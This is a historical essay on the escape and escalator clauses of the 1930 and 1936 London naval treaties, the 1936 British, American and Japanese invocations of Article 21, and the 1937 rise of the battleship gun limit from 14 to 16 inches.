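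Five light cruisers were due for scrapping, and the Labour opposition blamed the Admiralty. George Hall told the Commons in May that the navy had switched from small cruisers to large ones in 1933 and accepted having fewer ships as a result. Baldwin had defended the Admiralty in 1935 by saying that foreign cruisers of 8,000 and 10,000 tons had forced it to build bigger. The two explanations could both be true. Article 21 required a government to say that foreign building had affected its security, but not to show that its shortage came from foreign building rather than its own choices.

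Washington treated the British request as it had treated the Japanese one. On 28 October Hull instructed the London embassy to tell Craigie that the United States had to insist on strict application of Article 21. The British and Japanese governments accepted this within days of each other in December.

On 17 December Kawahara, a secretary at the Japanese embassy in Washington, called at the State Department to ask whether the United States would object to the terms of a Japanese notice. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the conversation. Japan wanted to say that "the requirements of national defense in the present international situation" made it necessary to keep the submarines. It also wanted to make clear that it still held to its original claim and was invoking the article partly because the Americans had suggested it.

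The Americans replied with an informal statement, handed to Kawahara, that accepted Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, on condition that Japan used Article 21, the treaty's only method for raising tonnage limits. Dooman said the forthcoming notice would resolve the question to everyone's satisfaction.

Japan's proposed reason did not mention new construction by an outside power, the only trigger in Article 21. Newspapers had expected Japan to cite Soviet submarines in the Pacific, but American officials did not ask it to. After objecting to the form of Japan's claim for three months, they accepted its substance in one afternoon.

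On the same day Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, told the Commons that Britain expected to use Article 21 to keep the five cruisers. According to Hansard, he cited "the deterioration of the general international situation" and said that the United States had promised not to object if Britain acted on grounds of national security. Hoare did not mention foreign construction either. By then the three governments seem to have treated any serious worry about security as grounds for using the clause, although its text was much narrower.

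Britain gave formal notice by 22 December. The Press' *Britain to Retain Five Cruisers* (1936) reported that Britain had promised to keep the ships for no more than five years of peacetime service and to rearm them with lighter guns as anti-aircraft vessels. Article 21 did not require this promise. Britain was evidently willing to limit its own increase to get a friendly answer, as it had tried to do with the destroyers in May.

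Japan responded by keeping one old ship, the *Tsushima*, of 3,120 tons, which it had been due to dispose of by the end of the year. Saito announced this in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, a note of 29 December, which lists the five British cruisers as *Cardiff*, *Ceres*, *Caledon*, *Calypso* and *Caradoc*. The British ships displaced a little over 4,000 tons each, so at the treaty's ratio for light cruisers Japan could have claimed more than 10,000 tons in return. It took less than a third of that.

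The United States also claimed a proportionate increase in cruisers, though it had no over-age cruisers to keep. It had already told its embassy in Tokyo, on 5 November, to announce that it would keep 19,000 tons of destroyers under Article 17 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. That article allowed a party to transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to a tenth of its allowance in the category that received it.

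The American figure of 19,000 tons is exactly a tenth of 190,000, not of the original 150,000, so the government seems to have applied the percentage to the allowance as already enlarged under Article 21. The Evening Star's *British Naval Strength* (1936) gave the resulting totals as 209,000 tons of destroyers for the United States and 190,000 for Britain. A proportionate increase preserved the ratio between the two navies only as long as neither could add more tonnage under another provision.

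The main announcements of 1936 were these:

| Date | Government | Tonnage or ships kept | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Britain | 40,000 tons of destroyers | Its own invocation of Article 21 |
| 14 August | United States | 40,000 tons of destroyers | Reply to Britain |
| 31 August | Japan | 11,059 tons of destroyers | Reply to Britain |
| 5 November | United States | 19,000 tons of destroyers | Transfer under Article 17 |
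| By 22 December | Britain | Five light cruisers | Its own invocation of Article 21 |
| 28 December | Japan | 15,598 tons of submarines | Its own invocation of Article 21 |
| 29 December | Japan | The cruiser *Tsushima* | Reply to Britain |
| 29 December | United States | A proportionate amount of cruiser tonnage | Reply to Britain |
| 30 December | United States | A proportionate amount of submarine tonnage | Reply to Japan |

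A British complaint about submarines in Europe had thus led three governments to raise their limits in three categories. The New Zealand Herald had warned in a September editorial that a Mediterranean problem had spread to the Pacific and might speed up a naval building race there. The first point was fair. On the second, every ship in the table already existed, and when an MP asked Hoare whether the cruiser decision would affect the other powers' building programmes, he answered that it might raise questions of scrapping, but certainly not of building.

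The 1936 notices were also a mild test of the clause because they came so late. Part III expired on 31 December, so Japan's submarine notice changed its legal limit for only three days, and no party had to spend years under limits that another had raised. The notices still mattered because they let each government legally keep ships that it could not have recovered in January if it had scrapped them. If Britain had given notice in 1932, the United States and Japan would have had four years to build new ships in reply, and the exchange might have gone differently.

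On 30 December James Dunn, who headed the State Department's Western European division, told the British embassy that his government still favoured reducing armaments and regretted that invoking Article 21 had made an increase necessary. Admiral Nagano, the Japanese navy minister, welcomed the end of the treaties in a New Year message, saying it had freed Japan from unjust restriction. Japan had walked out of the London conference in January 1936 and had not signed the replacement treaty.

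## The 1936 treaty: five ways out of the limits

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which therefore ended for all five parties on 31 December 1936. The limits of the 1930 treaty expired on the same day. Britain, the United States and France signed a successor in London on 25 March 1936. It had no cap on total tonnage, but it limited the size and guns of each new ship and required the parties to tell one another in advance what they would build. It also contained five provisions under which a limit could rise or a party could depart from its obligations.

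### Japan's demand for equality

Japan objected to the ratio. In preliminary talks in London in October 1934, its delegates proposed a "common upper limit" up to which every navy could build. According to Hall, they argued that the smaller powers would build only what their own security required. They also wanted to abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which they considered offensive weapons. If the other powers kept their battleships, Japan would insist on up to 120,000 tons of submarines, more than twice its allowance under the 1930 treaty.

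Under the Washington figures for capital ships, equality at the British and American level would have let Japan add 210,000 tons to its 315,000, while equality at the Japanese level would have required Britain and the United States to give up 210,000 tons each. Davis told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that parity would amount to Japanese superiority, because the countries differed in their needs and vulnerability. This argument was stronger for Britain, which could never send its whole fleet to the Pacific, than for the United States, which could. Japan later offered to let Britain exceed the common limit because of its wider responsibilities, but it would not give up parity with the United States.

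The British proposed a compromise in which Japan would receive formal equality and each power would then make a "voluntary" declaration of its building plans, with the Japanese plans roughly preserving the existing ratio. Matsudaira, the Japanese ambassador, answered that his government could not accept "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios". British ministers then considered letting Japan close the gap slowly until 1942 and faster after that. They did not show this plan to the Americans, who would have refused it.

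Japan asked the other Washington powers to give notice jointly, so that it would not have to end the treaty alone, but none agreed. Saito delivered the notice in Washington, stating that Japan did not intend to enlarge its navy aggressively and hoped for a new agreement. Two days earlier, Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, had guessed that Japan would never invite a naval race and would make new proposals before the treaty expired. About 47 per cent of Japan's budget already went to the army and navy, and he did not see how it could afford to match the American fleet. He expected a compromise once the United States had built up to its treaty limits. But when the conference met a year later, Japan made the same demand.

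### Giving up total tonnage

The British were moving away from tonnage totals before the conference met, partly because of their agreement with Germany. When talks opened in London on 4 June 1935, Joachim von Ribbentrop, the chief German delegate, demanded that Britain recognise Germany's decision to build a fleet 35 per cent as large as the British one, or about 400,000 tons. Britain accepted two days later. According to Hall, the Admiralty reasoned that Germany would reach that level with or without British consent. With Japan at 64 per cent of British strength, the two fleets together would come to 99 per cent, which just preserved a two-power standard against them.

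This figure depended on Japan staying at 64 per cent, although Japan had just renounced the treaty that held it there. The agreement also angered France, which Britain informed only as a courtesy. France refused naval negotiations for about six months, and when Britain proposed that each power declare its building plans several years ahead, France would agree only to exchange information a year at a time. In July Robert Craigie, still the Foreign Office's naval negotiator, concluded that there was little hope of limiting numbers and that Britain should concentrate on the size and guns of ships. The government publicly renounced ratios the same month.

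President Roosevelt took longer to give way. On 19 November, shortly before his delegates sailed, he told them to keep pressing for limits on numbers. If Japan withdrew, they could accept qualitative limits, provided that an escape clause let the parties exceed them in response to a state that had not signed. That clause became Article 25 of the treaty.

The conference opened on 9 December 1935. *Impasse Reached*, a cable of 15 January 1936 on Papers Past, reports that Admiral Nagano, the Japanese delegate, again proposed the common upper limit to the main committee, and the other delegates explained their objections. The committee adjourned, and Japan then announced its withdrawal. In another report on Papers Past, its spokesman blamed the other powers for refusing equality and denied that Japan meant to build up to the British and American level. The American press took the news calmly.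 The U.S. Naval Institute cites a Washington Post editorial that found "no cause for excitement".

The four remaining powers could agree on limits for individual ships because these applied equally to all and did not rank one navy below another. Japan had refused to discuss such limits until numbers were settled. This is understandable, since a navy with fewer ships has more reason to want each one to be larger than its opponent's.

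Italy then dropped out. On 27 February Grandi, now the Italian ambassador in London, told the British that Italy could not sign while the League of Nations kept sanctions on it over Ethiopia. He said Italy would publicly blame the failure to reduce the size of battleships, although it had no real objection to the limits. France hesitated to sign without Italy and nearly dropped out too. Craigie and Davis discussed an Anglo-American text that would take effect if one more power joined, which could have been Germany. When the French heard of this, they agreed on 3 March to sign, four days before German troops entered the Rhineland.

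### The limits and the four months' notice

The articles below come from the full text of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* on NavWeaps, a naval reference site. A new capital ship could still displace up to 35,000 tons, but its guns could not exceed 14 inches, two inches less than under the Washington treaty. The limit for aircraft carriers fell from 27,000 tons to 23,000, and submarines could not exceed 2,000 tons. Until 1943 the parties would not lay down any cruiser with guns above 6.1 inches, or any light cruiser above 8,000 tons. They also agreed not to lay down capital ships of less than 17,500 tons. The resulting gap between cruisers and capital ships ruled out ships like Germany's "pocket battleships", which were the size of a large cruiser but had much heavier guns.

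A party could build as many permitted ships as it liked if it told the others first. In the first four months of each year it had to send them its annual programme, giving the number of ships of each type and the calibre of each ship's largest gun. It also had to report each ship's displacement, dimensions, speed, horsepower, fuel and armament, among other details. It could not lay the keel until the others had held both the programme and these particulars for four months. If it made an important change to the design before laying the keel, the four months started again. A ship missing from the programme had to wait for the next one.

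A government that decided in June to build an extra battleship would have had to put it in the following January's programme and could not have laid the keel until May. This eleven-month delay was the treaty's only restraint on the number of ships. The parties also promised to keep one another's information confidential until the country that supplied it had published it, so Japan could not learn the programmes from the newspapers before then.

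### Articles 4(2) and 6(2): battleship guns and cruisers

Under Article 4(2), the 14-inch limit would rise to 16 inches unless every party to the Washington treaty agreed to observe it before the new treaty came into force, and no later than 1 April 1937. Japan had left the conference and Italy had declined to sign, so from the start two of the five parties had not agreed to the limit.

Article 4(2) was an automatic clause, which changes a limit when a stated condition is met. Nobody had to give notice, claim a threat or consult the others. A government's failure to promise to keep to the 14-inch limit was enough to trigger it, even if no one built a 16-inch gun. A later promise would not have brought the 14-inch limit back. But the clause could only raise the limit from 14 to 16 inches, the old Washington figure, and every party would know the new limit on the day it took effect.

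The other four provisions let a party depart from its obligations if it chose. Article 6(2) was the closest to Article 21 of the 1930 treaty. It allowed a party to build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, including ships with 8-inch guns, if it judged that another power's cruiser building had materially affected its security. That party had to notify the others and give its reasons. Each of them then had the same right, and the 1930 rule that an increase must be proportionate did not apply.

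Building by "any Power", including the parties themselves, could trigger the article, and light cruisers of permitted size counted if there were enough of them. Britain's planned cruiser programme could in principle have freed the United States to return to heavy cruisers. The article waived the cruiser limits but not the rules on advance notice, so a government that invoked it in June would still have had to wait until the following May to lay its first keel.

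### Article 24: war

A party at war could suspend any or all of its obligations if it considered that the war materially affected its naval defence. It had to notify the others promptly and specify what it was suspending. The others would then consult on which obligations they might suspend too, and if they could not agree, each could suspend any or all of its own. When the fighting ended, all the parties were to fix a date for the suspended obligations to resume.

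This followed the Washington treaty's war provision, which had also let the other parties suspend their obligations if consultation failed. Neither treaty required a neutral party to show that the war endangered it, so a colonial war fought by France could have freed the United States from every limit. The drafters presumably accepted this because a neutral would not want to be held to limits while another party built without any.

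### Article 25: a non-party's oversized ship

Article 25 covered the case Roosevelt had in mind. If a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a capital ship, carrier or submarine that broke the treaty's limits, each party could depart from those limits as far as it considered necessary for its security. Authorising a single ship was enough, even if no work had begun, which would have settled a question that Article 21 of the 1930 treaty left open.

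A party that wanted to use the right had to tell the others "precisely the nature and extent of the proposed departures", and give its reasons. All the parties then had to consult and try to agree on keeping the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, unless the parties had agreed otherwise, each could depart from the limits on battleships, carriers, cruisers and submarines while the treaty remained in force. Each could also change its annual programme and redesign ships already under construction, without the usual four months' delay.

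A party's departure from the limits did not have to involve the type of ship that prompted it, so a non-party's oversized submarine could have released the parties from the battleship limit. The main safeguard against this was consultation, which Article 25 required before a party gained the right to build, rather than after, as in 1930. But consultation could not bind a party to a smaller departure without its consent, so a government determined to build much larger ships had only to wait out the three months.

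The text is less clear about who decided whether the trigger had occurred. Each party judged for itself how much its security required, but the article treated the oversized ship as a fact and gave no way to establish it. In July 1937 Earl Stanhope, a minister who had signed the treaty for Britain, explained the government's view to the House of Lords. According to Papers Past's *Naval Armaments*, a cable on the debate, he said the Admiralty would watch the situation carefully, and that Britain could invoke the escalator clause if it found that Japan or any other nation was building ships beyond the limits. He did not explain what would count as such a finding.

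The treaty's system of notice made secrecy a greater problem than it had been in 1930. A party knew the displacement and guns of another party's battleship at least four months before work on it began, but a non-party had no duty to report anything, and the treaty did not provide for inspection. If a non-party had secretly laid down a 45,000-ton ship and the parties had learned of it a year later, they could not have begun a ship of the same size until fifteen months after the non-party began its own, even if they gave notice at once. They would also have needed to know roughly how large the ship was, since their notice had to specify the size of the ship they would build in response.

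Secrecy had mattered less under the 1930 treaty because Article 21 did not depend on any particular ship. A British government could point to the known size of the French submarine fleet without needing details of each boat. When Britain invited Japan to join the 1936 system, the only advantage it could offer was advance information about other navies. Hall concludes that the Japanese valued their freedom not to report their own building more highly.

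### Article 26: any other change of circumstances

Article 26 covered any other change of circumstances that, in a party's opinion, materially affected its security. The wording came from Article XXI of the Washington treaty, but that article provided only for a conference. Under Article 26, a party notified the others of the changes it wanted and consulted them on whether any were necessary. After three months, unless they had all agreed otherwise, that party could go ahead, and so could the others.

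Article 26 released a party from much less than Article 25 did. The party could depart only from the current year's building programme, and had to stay within the limits on each ship. If Japan had laid down ten battleships of 35,000 tons with 14-inch guns, Article 25 would not have applied, because none of them would have broken a limit. Under Article 26, the United States could have added battleships and started them after three months, while the ordinary rules might have required it to wait nearly a year.

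The article did not allow a party to complain about another party's building within the limits. Without this exception, Britain and the United States could have revised their programmes in response to each other every year.

| | Trigger | Who judges | Delay | What is released | What others may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4(2) | A Washington power does not accept the 14-inch limit by the deadline | Nobody | None | The battleship gun limit, which rises to 16 inches | The new limit applies to all |
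| Article 6(2) | Any power's cruiser building | The party invoking it | None after notice, but the four-month rule still applies | Cruiser limits, up to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns | The same, at once |
| Article 24 | A party is at war | The party at war | None | Any or all obligations, until after the war | Suspend any or all obligations if consultation fails |
| Article 25 | A non-party's capital ship, carrier or submarine breaks the limits | Each party judges its needs; the text names no judge of the ship itself | Three months | Limits on each ship until the end of 1942, and the year's programme | The same, after the same three months |
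| Article 26 | Any other change of circumstances, except parties' permitted building | The party invoking it | Three months | The current year's programme only | The same, after the same three months |

Davis defended this looseness before the senators in May 1936. He argued that Japan had denounced the Washington treaty because it was too rigid, and that a more flexible treaty might last longer. However, Japan's note had complained of the ratio, which an escape clause would not have removed. The Senate approved the treaty five days later, without a dissenting vote, after two hours of debate. Senator William King still objected that it would tie the hands of Britain and the United States while Japan, Italy and Germany stayed outside, according to the Gisborne Times' *World's Navies* (1936). Article 25 answered King's objection, but only if the parties found out about the outsiders' ships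 in time.

Hall takes the opposite view from King's and calls the loopholes "big enough to steam a battleship through". This seems right about Articles 24 and 25, but Articles 6(2) and 26 were narrower. He also points out that the treaty's value depended on how many other navies accepted its terms, because a single power building in secret could create enough uncertainty to make the others use the clauses.

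The treaty was to last until 31 December 1942, with talks on a successor beginning in the last quarter of 1940. Under Article 29, none of its provisions would set a precedent for any future treaty, so nobody could cite the 1936 escape clauses as an agreed standard in 1941. This protected governments that had accepted terms they did not want repeated, such as the United States, which still hoped to return to limits on total tonnage.

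### Britain's agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union

Britain sought separate agreements to bring other navies under the same limits, and it delayed ratifying the treaty until it had an agreement with Germany. France had objected to including Germany in the conference because that would imply accepting German violations of the 1919 peace settlement. A minister told the Lords that Germany was willing to sign if the Soviet Union, the other large power on the Baltic, took on similar obligations (Hansard, 1937). British officials negotiated with Germany and the Soviet Union in parallel and signed both agreements on 17 July 1937.

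The Soviet Union wanted its Far Eastern fleet left out because Japan had accepted no limits. *Naval Agreements*, a November 1937 article in Papers Past, prints the terms. The limits would not bind the Soviet fleet in the Far East until the Soviet Union and Japan made an agreement, but the Soviet government promised not to exceed them there unless Japan or another Far Eastern power did so first. It would then have to notify Britain before laying down any ships over the limits, and it could not use those ships elsewhere or transfer them to the Baltic or the Black Sea.

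The Soviet clause was also an escalator clause, and in one respect it was more careful than Article 25. Unlike Article 25, it required any ship built in response to a Japanese battleship to stay in the Pacific, so that Germany would have no new Soviet ship to match in the Baltic. But it did not require consultation or a three-month wait, and the Soviet Union did not have to report ships of ordinary size in the Far East. According to Hansard, an opposition speaker in the Commons complained of this "complete secrecy". The British had therefore accepted Soviet concealment, even though the same kind of concealment by another government made Article 25 hard to apply.

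Cruisers caused more trouble because the Soviet Union asked for nine or ten ships of 8,000 tons with 7.1-inch guns, which the 1936 treaty prohibited until 1943. Hall explains that Soviet arsenals could not easily switch to a smaller gun, while the Timaru Herald's *Naval Treaties* (1937) attributed the request to Japanese cruiser development. The two sides settled on seven ships.

Germany's 1935 agreement with Britain entitled it to five heavy cruisers, but Germany had privately agreed to build only three as long as no other power laid down more ships of that type. When Britain told the Germans about the Soviet cruisers, they replied that the promise had lapsed, and Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, accepted this. The Germans said they would build the fourth and fifth only if special circumstances compelled them to, but another article on Papers Past reported that work on them would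 begin soon. The Soviet ships also gave Britain, France and the United States grounds for using Article 6(2), which applied to prohibited cruisers built by any power.

The Soviet Union's other request was for a reservation allowing 16-inch guns on its first two capital ships. In December 1936, Bingham reported from London that this was the main point still open in both sets of talks. The British were inclined to give way because they doubted that Soviet yards could build such ships soon. By July 1937 the point no longer mattered. The Timaru Herald's *Bilateral Naval Treaties* (1937) reported that neither agreement contained a 14-inch limit, because Japan had refused to accept one and the rule was no longer needed.

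The 1936 treaty came into force on 29 July 1937, seven months late, and the agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union followed on 4 November, according to The Press' *Naval Agreement Ratified* (1937). The American government thought the two agreements worthless and would neither object to nor endorse them. Poland and the Scandinavian countries signed similar agreements in 1938, and Italy joined the treaty that December. Turkey was still raising objections in 1939.

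## 1937: the gun limit goes from 14 to 16 inches

Under Article 4(2) of the 1936 treaty, the limit on battleship guns would be 14 inches if all five Washington powers accepted that figure by 1 April 1937, and 16 inches otherwise. Italy had not signed the treaty but did not object to the 14-inch limit, so over the winter the British concentrated on Japan.

### The approach to Tokyo

Robert Craigie began by approaching Shigeru Yoshida, the Japanese ambassador in London. In early December 1936 the British told the Japanese that Britain needed an answer by the end of the year, but Craigie was prepared to accept less than a formal promise. According to Bingham, he spoke of a "semiofficial" assurance that Japan had no plans for ships with guns above 14 inches and would notify Britain before taking any step towards building them. Article 4(2) required an agreement to observe the limit, so a statement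 of present plans might not have satisfied it. Craigie asked the Americans to be patient with Japan until the end of the month. On 10 December Moore told the Tokyo embassy that Washington was holding back (*The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*).

Yoshida could not get a reply from his government, and the British believed that Admiral Nagano, the navy minister, was blocking one. On 18 December Grew sent Washington the Japanese newspapers' account of a talk Nagano had given to party politicians. In it, Nagano objected that the new treaty did not make each signatory disclose its whole defence plan. He also said that the Japanese navy would keep its construction secret, because publishing its plans would drag the country into a naval competition.

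According to the same telegram, Sir Robert Clive, the British ambassador in Tokyo, had told Grew in confidence that his government had information that the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch as well as 16-inch guns. The British naval attaché thought the navy was probably using specially built monitors, small, slow ships that carry a few very heavy guns. The American attaché had no direct information about the tests. The attachés in Tokyo generally expected Japan to reject the 14-inch limit, and thought it could build battleships as large as 50,000 tons. They reasoned that such ships might make existing battleships obsolete and so give Japan parity in quality.

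An 18-inch gun would have needed a ship far above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal MP, put its size at about 57,000 tons in a Commons debate on 20 July 1937 (Hansard 1937). If Clive's information was right, a 16-inch limit would restrain Japan no better than a 14-inch one. Grew had this information second-hand, and his telegram does not give its origin. Japan was in fact preparing the *Yamato* class, with 18-inch guns, but this does not confirm the detail about monitors.

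Duff Cooper, who had succeeded Hoare at the Admiralty, did not mention the report in the July debate. He told Churchill and A. V. Alexander, the Labour spokesman, "We have no information with regard to anything larger than the 16-inch gun." When another member pressed him, he said more narrowly that he had no information that Japan was constructing anything larger. A report of tests is compatible with the second statement but not with the first, unless the Admiralty had discounted the report by then.

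In January 1937 the British took the question to Tokyo. Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, outlined what Clive would say there. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had agreed to 14 inches, though two Soviet battleships might carry larger guns. Japan had to decide whether to be the only country opposing the limit, and London hoped it would treat the question as more political than technical.

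The list was less firm than it appeared. Germany and the Soviet Union did not sign their agreements until July, and Article 4(2) did not depend on them anyway. *The Ambassador in Italy (Phillips) to the Secretary of State* quotes Italy's assurance of 12 January, which held only if "all the leading naval powers accepted" the same maximum, so one refusal would release Italy too.

Clive would also ask Japan to do nothing that would lead other powers to invoke the escalator clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". This warning concerned Japanese shipbuilding. A refusal to accept 14 inches would only raise the gun limit to 16, but a Japanese battleship that broke the treaty's limits would let the parties use Article 25 to depart from nearly all of those limits.

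The British made their case on 18 January, orally and in writing. Hull (1937), in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*, reported that the Japanese opposed limiting the size of ships without limiting their numbers, but had promised a definite reply in a week or a little more. The reply took two months. The Auckland Star's *Britain Will Stick to Guns* (1937) carried a report of 19 March that the Japanese government had verbally told Clive it refused. According to Hansard (1937), Anthony Eden told the Commons that the Japanese foreign minister had communicated his government's reply on 27 March.

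Papers Past's *Naval Building*, a cable based on the Tokyo correspondent of The Times, summarised the arguments in the Japanese press. Newspapers called the British request a manoeuvre to trap Japan in permanent inferiority or make it take the blame for a new naval race. They also pointed out that the limit would apply only to new ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937), a digest of press reports, all fifteen British capital ships had 15-inch or 16-inch guns, as did three American ships and two Japanese. The complaint about existing ships was therefore reasonable for Britain but weak for the United States, which had only one more such ship than Japan.

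The correspondent also noted two milder reports. A Japanese news agency repeated that naval circles would still attend a conference that dealt with numbers as well as size. The *Asahi Shimbun*, a leading newspaper, wrote that Japan would not take hostile measures such as mounting larger guns on its new ships.

### The deadline passes

On 1 April the limit rose automatically to 16 inches. Duff Cooper later told the Commons that the limit was to change if a Washington power "gave notice" that it could not accept 14 inches, but it would have changed even if no power had given notice. Japan's formal refusal only gave the other governments five days' warning.

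The 14-inch limit was never in force, although accounts of the treaty usually describe a rise from 14 to 16 inches. The old treaties had lapsed in December 1936 and the new one did not come into force until late July, so for the first seven months of 1937 no general treaty limited the size or guns of British and American battleships. The U.S. Naval Institute's digest quotes a March statement by the Admiralty that Britain was observing the new limits while it waited to ratify them.

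On 7 April an MP suggested to Eden that the Japanese decision had made the treaty practically worthless. Eden disagreed and said the government did not intend to ask for a revision at present. Article 4(2) affected only the gun limit, so the 35,000-ton limit, the rules for other ships and the exchange of building programmes remained for Britain to ratify that summer.

### Washington asks again

In June 1936 Congress voted the first money for two American battleships, on condition that another party to the 1930 treaty began to replace its own capital ships. Roosevelt (1937), in *Statement by President Roosevelt*, ordered construction on 8 January, citing two British ships and the French *Jean Bart*, laid down on 12 December. Japan's refusal therefore affected only the choice of guns, because the American law had its own escalator clause, which other parties could trigger by building within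 their treaty rights.

The American navy had wanted 16-inch guns for some time. In July 1936, according to Hansard (1936), an MP asked about a statement by the acting navy secretary that the United States meant to change to them because Japan had not joined the treaty. By 22 March 1937 officers were telling reporters that the high command had chosen 16-inch guns, but Roosevelt had not yet decided.

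On 2 June Hull asked the London embassy whether the British had any hope of learning Japan's naval plans. Bingham answered the next day that about two months earlier the British attaché in Tokyo had given the Japanese a copy of the British naval estimates and asked whether Japan would do the same. The Japanese had promised to consider the request but had not replied.

On 4 June Hull told the American ambassadors in Britain, France, Italy and Japan to ask the same question: would each government keep to 14 inches even though the treaty no longer required it? They were to request an answer before 21 June. The United States would accept the lower calibre if the other principal naval powers did, but the President had to decide soon. An hour later Hull told Bingham to explain to the British that the inquiry was "intended primarily for the Japanese Government". Grew had warned in December that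 the Japanese government would find it difficult to appear to yield to foreign pressure over the navy, and a question put to four countries at once was perhaps easier for it to answer.

Because the treaty limit was now 16 inches, favourable answers to the American request for a 14-inch limit would have produced only parallel promises. Italy repeated its conditional promise. The Northern Advocate's *U.S. Again Tries For 14-Inch Gun Limit* (1937) reported that Britain and France were also understood to have replied favourably, while Japan opposed the limit unless there was a complete naval agreement. A Tokyo correspondent explained in the Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) that nothing since March had made the Japanese navy more willing to give up "the advantages of liberty and secrecy".

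*Mounting Big Guns* (*Poverty Bay Herald*, 1937) reported from Washington on 10 July that the State Department had announced 16-inch guns. It added that Washington believed Japan did not intend to go above 16 inches and had refused the 14-inch limit because it would accept no limits without parity. That reason agrees with everything the Japanese had said since 1934, but the belief that Japan would stop at 16 inches was only a guess, and it did not fit what Clive had told Grew seven months before.

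### Gun orders and keels

Britain could not wait for the deadline, let alone for the American inquiry, because a battleship's heavy guns and turrets took so long to make that the navy had to order them well before it laid the keel. In July 1936 the Admiralty ordered that year's two battleships, the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales*, so that builders could lay the keels as soon as the old treaties expired. Sir Samuel Hoare, then navy minister, told Parliament that the complete specifications would not be ready until October. The ships would carry 14-inch guns, as planned in the treaty signed in March.

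The Admiralty expected Japan to refuse the 14-inch limit and hoped to give the three battleships of the 1937 programme 16-inch guns, according to Matthew Wright, who draws on standard histories of the ships in an article for the naval history site Navy General Board. But Japanese diplomats would not reveal their decision early, and the Admiralty had to order the guns by late 1936. It therefore used the *King George V* design again for all three ships.

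| | Britain, 1936 programme | Britain, 1937 programme | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | *King George V*, *Prince of Wales* | Three more of the same class | *North Carolina*, *Washington* |
| Orders | Ships ordered by July 1936 | Guns ordered by late 1936 | President's order, 8 January 1937 |
| Guns | 14-inch | 14-inch | 16-inch, announced July 1937 |
| Keels laid | 1 January 1937 | May to July 1937 | October 1937 and June 1938 |

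On 10 March 1937, according to the Auckland Star, Hoare told the Commons that Britain intended to "stick to 14-inch guns" even if larger ones appeared elsewhere, and that he hoped the other powers would follow. He presented this as a matter of principle, but the guns for all five ships were already on order, so changing their size would have meant delay.

The Admiralty also doubted that a 35,000-ton ship could carry 16-inch guns and still have enough armour and speed. Admiral Sir Roger Keyes, a retired officer who sat in the Commons, defended this view in the July debate. A battleship with 14-inch guns might be the better ship if its shells could pierce any armour that a 35,000-ton opponent carried and its own armour could stop 16-inch shells. So it is hard to tell how many British ships would have had 16-inch guns if Japan had answered sooner. Lead time can explain the choice of 14-inch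 guns for at most the three ships of 1937.

Churchill thought the difference in hitting power was serious. Nine 16-inch guns, he told the House, would fire a broadside nearly 50 per cent heavier than nine 14-inch guns. The figure follows from geometry, since the weight of a shell grows roughly with the cube of its diameter:

(16 ÷ 14)³ ≈ 1.49

The *King George V* class had ten guns to the American ships' nine, which reduces the American advantage to about 34 per cent on the same assumption. Churchill accepted that it was too late to change the five ships, which he said would cost £40 million in total. He asked the Admiralty to start altering its gun plant and to build an experimental 16-inch mounting, so that Britain would not lose another three years if it had to change. Six days earlier, Duff Cooper had said only that the effect of the American decision on future British ships was "receiving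 very close consideration" (Hansard, 1937).

History of War's *North Carolina class battleships* explains that the US Navy had agreed in October 1935 to a 14-inch limit if all the Washington powers accepted it. The navy then designed a ship that could take either four 14-inch guns or three 16-inch guns in each of its three turrets, for a total of twelve or nine. By the same cube rule, the nine 16-inch guns would fire about 12 per cent more weight than the twelve 14-inch guns.

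The timetable also helped. The Navy Department had prepared specifications for a hull with 16-inch guns for shipyards to collect on 30 March, but it postponed opening the bids until June, citing design problems. The first keel was laid in October. The interchangeable turrets allowed the ships to carry larger guns, but the designers had planned the armour to resist 14-inch shells, so it was not designed to withstand shells from the ships' own guns. The article wrongly describes the United States as using the escalator clause to adopt the larger guns. The limit had already changed for every party, so the American government did not have to invoke the clause.

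### Did the deadline give Japan a veto?

Japan had left the conference and had no obligations under the treaty, yet it could raise the gun limit for all the other powers by doing nothing. Four of the five Washington powers were willing to stay at 14 inches. If the *Asahi Shimbun* had been right that Japan intended to stay at 14 inches, the American navy would have moved to 16 while Japan did not. A clause triggered by actual ships would have avoided this.

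Article 4(2) can be defended on the ground that in 1935 the United States would accept a 14-inch limit only if every Washington power did, so a treaty without the clause would probably have set the limit at 16 inches from the start. On that view, Japan's refusal did not deprive the others of a limit they would otherwise have had, and the clause kept a 14-inch limit possible for a year. Japan also could not push the limit beyond 16 inches by refusing. If the clause had depended on actual ships instead, the parties would have had to know what Japan was building, and in July Duff Cooper could say only that they could be "fairly satisfied" that Japan was making 16-inch guns.

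The argument that the attempt did little harm is right for the United States, which had not committed itself to a gun when the deadline passed. It is less convincing for Britain. If Wright is correct about the Admiralty's hopes, three British battleships carried smaller guns because the answer came some months too late. A deadline of 1 October 1936 might have prevented this, since under an automatic clause Japan's silence would have had the same effect as a refusal. That date would still have been too late for the first two ships, which Britain had ordered within about four months of signing the treaty.

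The lost months brought little influence over Japan. Clive's appeal in January left Japan as the only naval power opposed, and its newspapers plainly resented the prospect of Japan being blamed. The blame lasted, and the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1937, General, Volume I* (1954), which prints the correspondence, attributes the failure to "Japanese refusal to accept limitation". But Japan's position did not change between January and June, and the American inquiry shows that the chance of a 14-inch agreement did not depend on the April date. Roosevelt could still have accepted the smaller gun in June, because the navy had not yet laid either keel and the turrets could take guns of both sizes.

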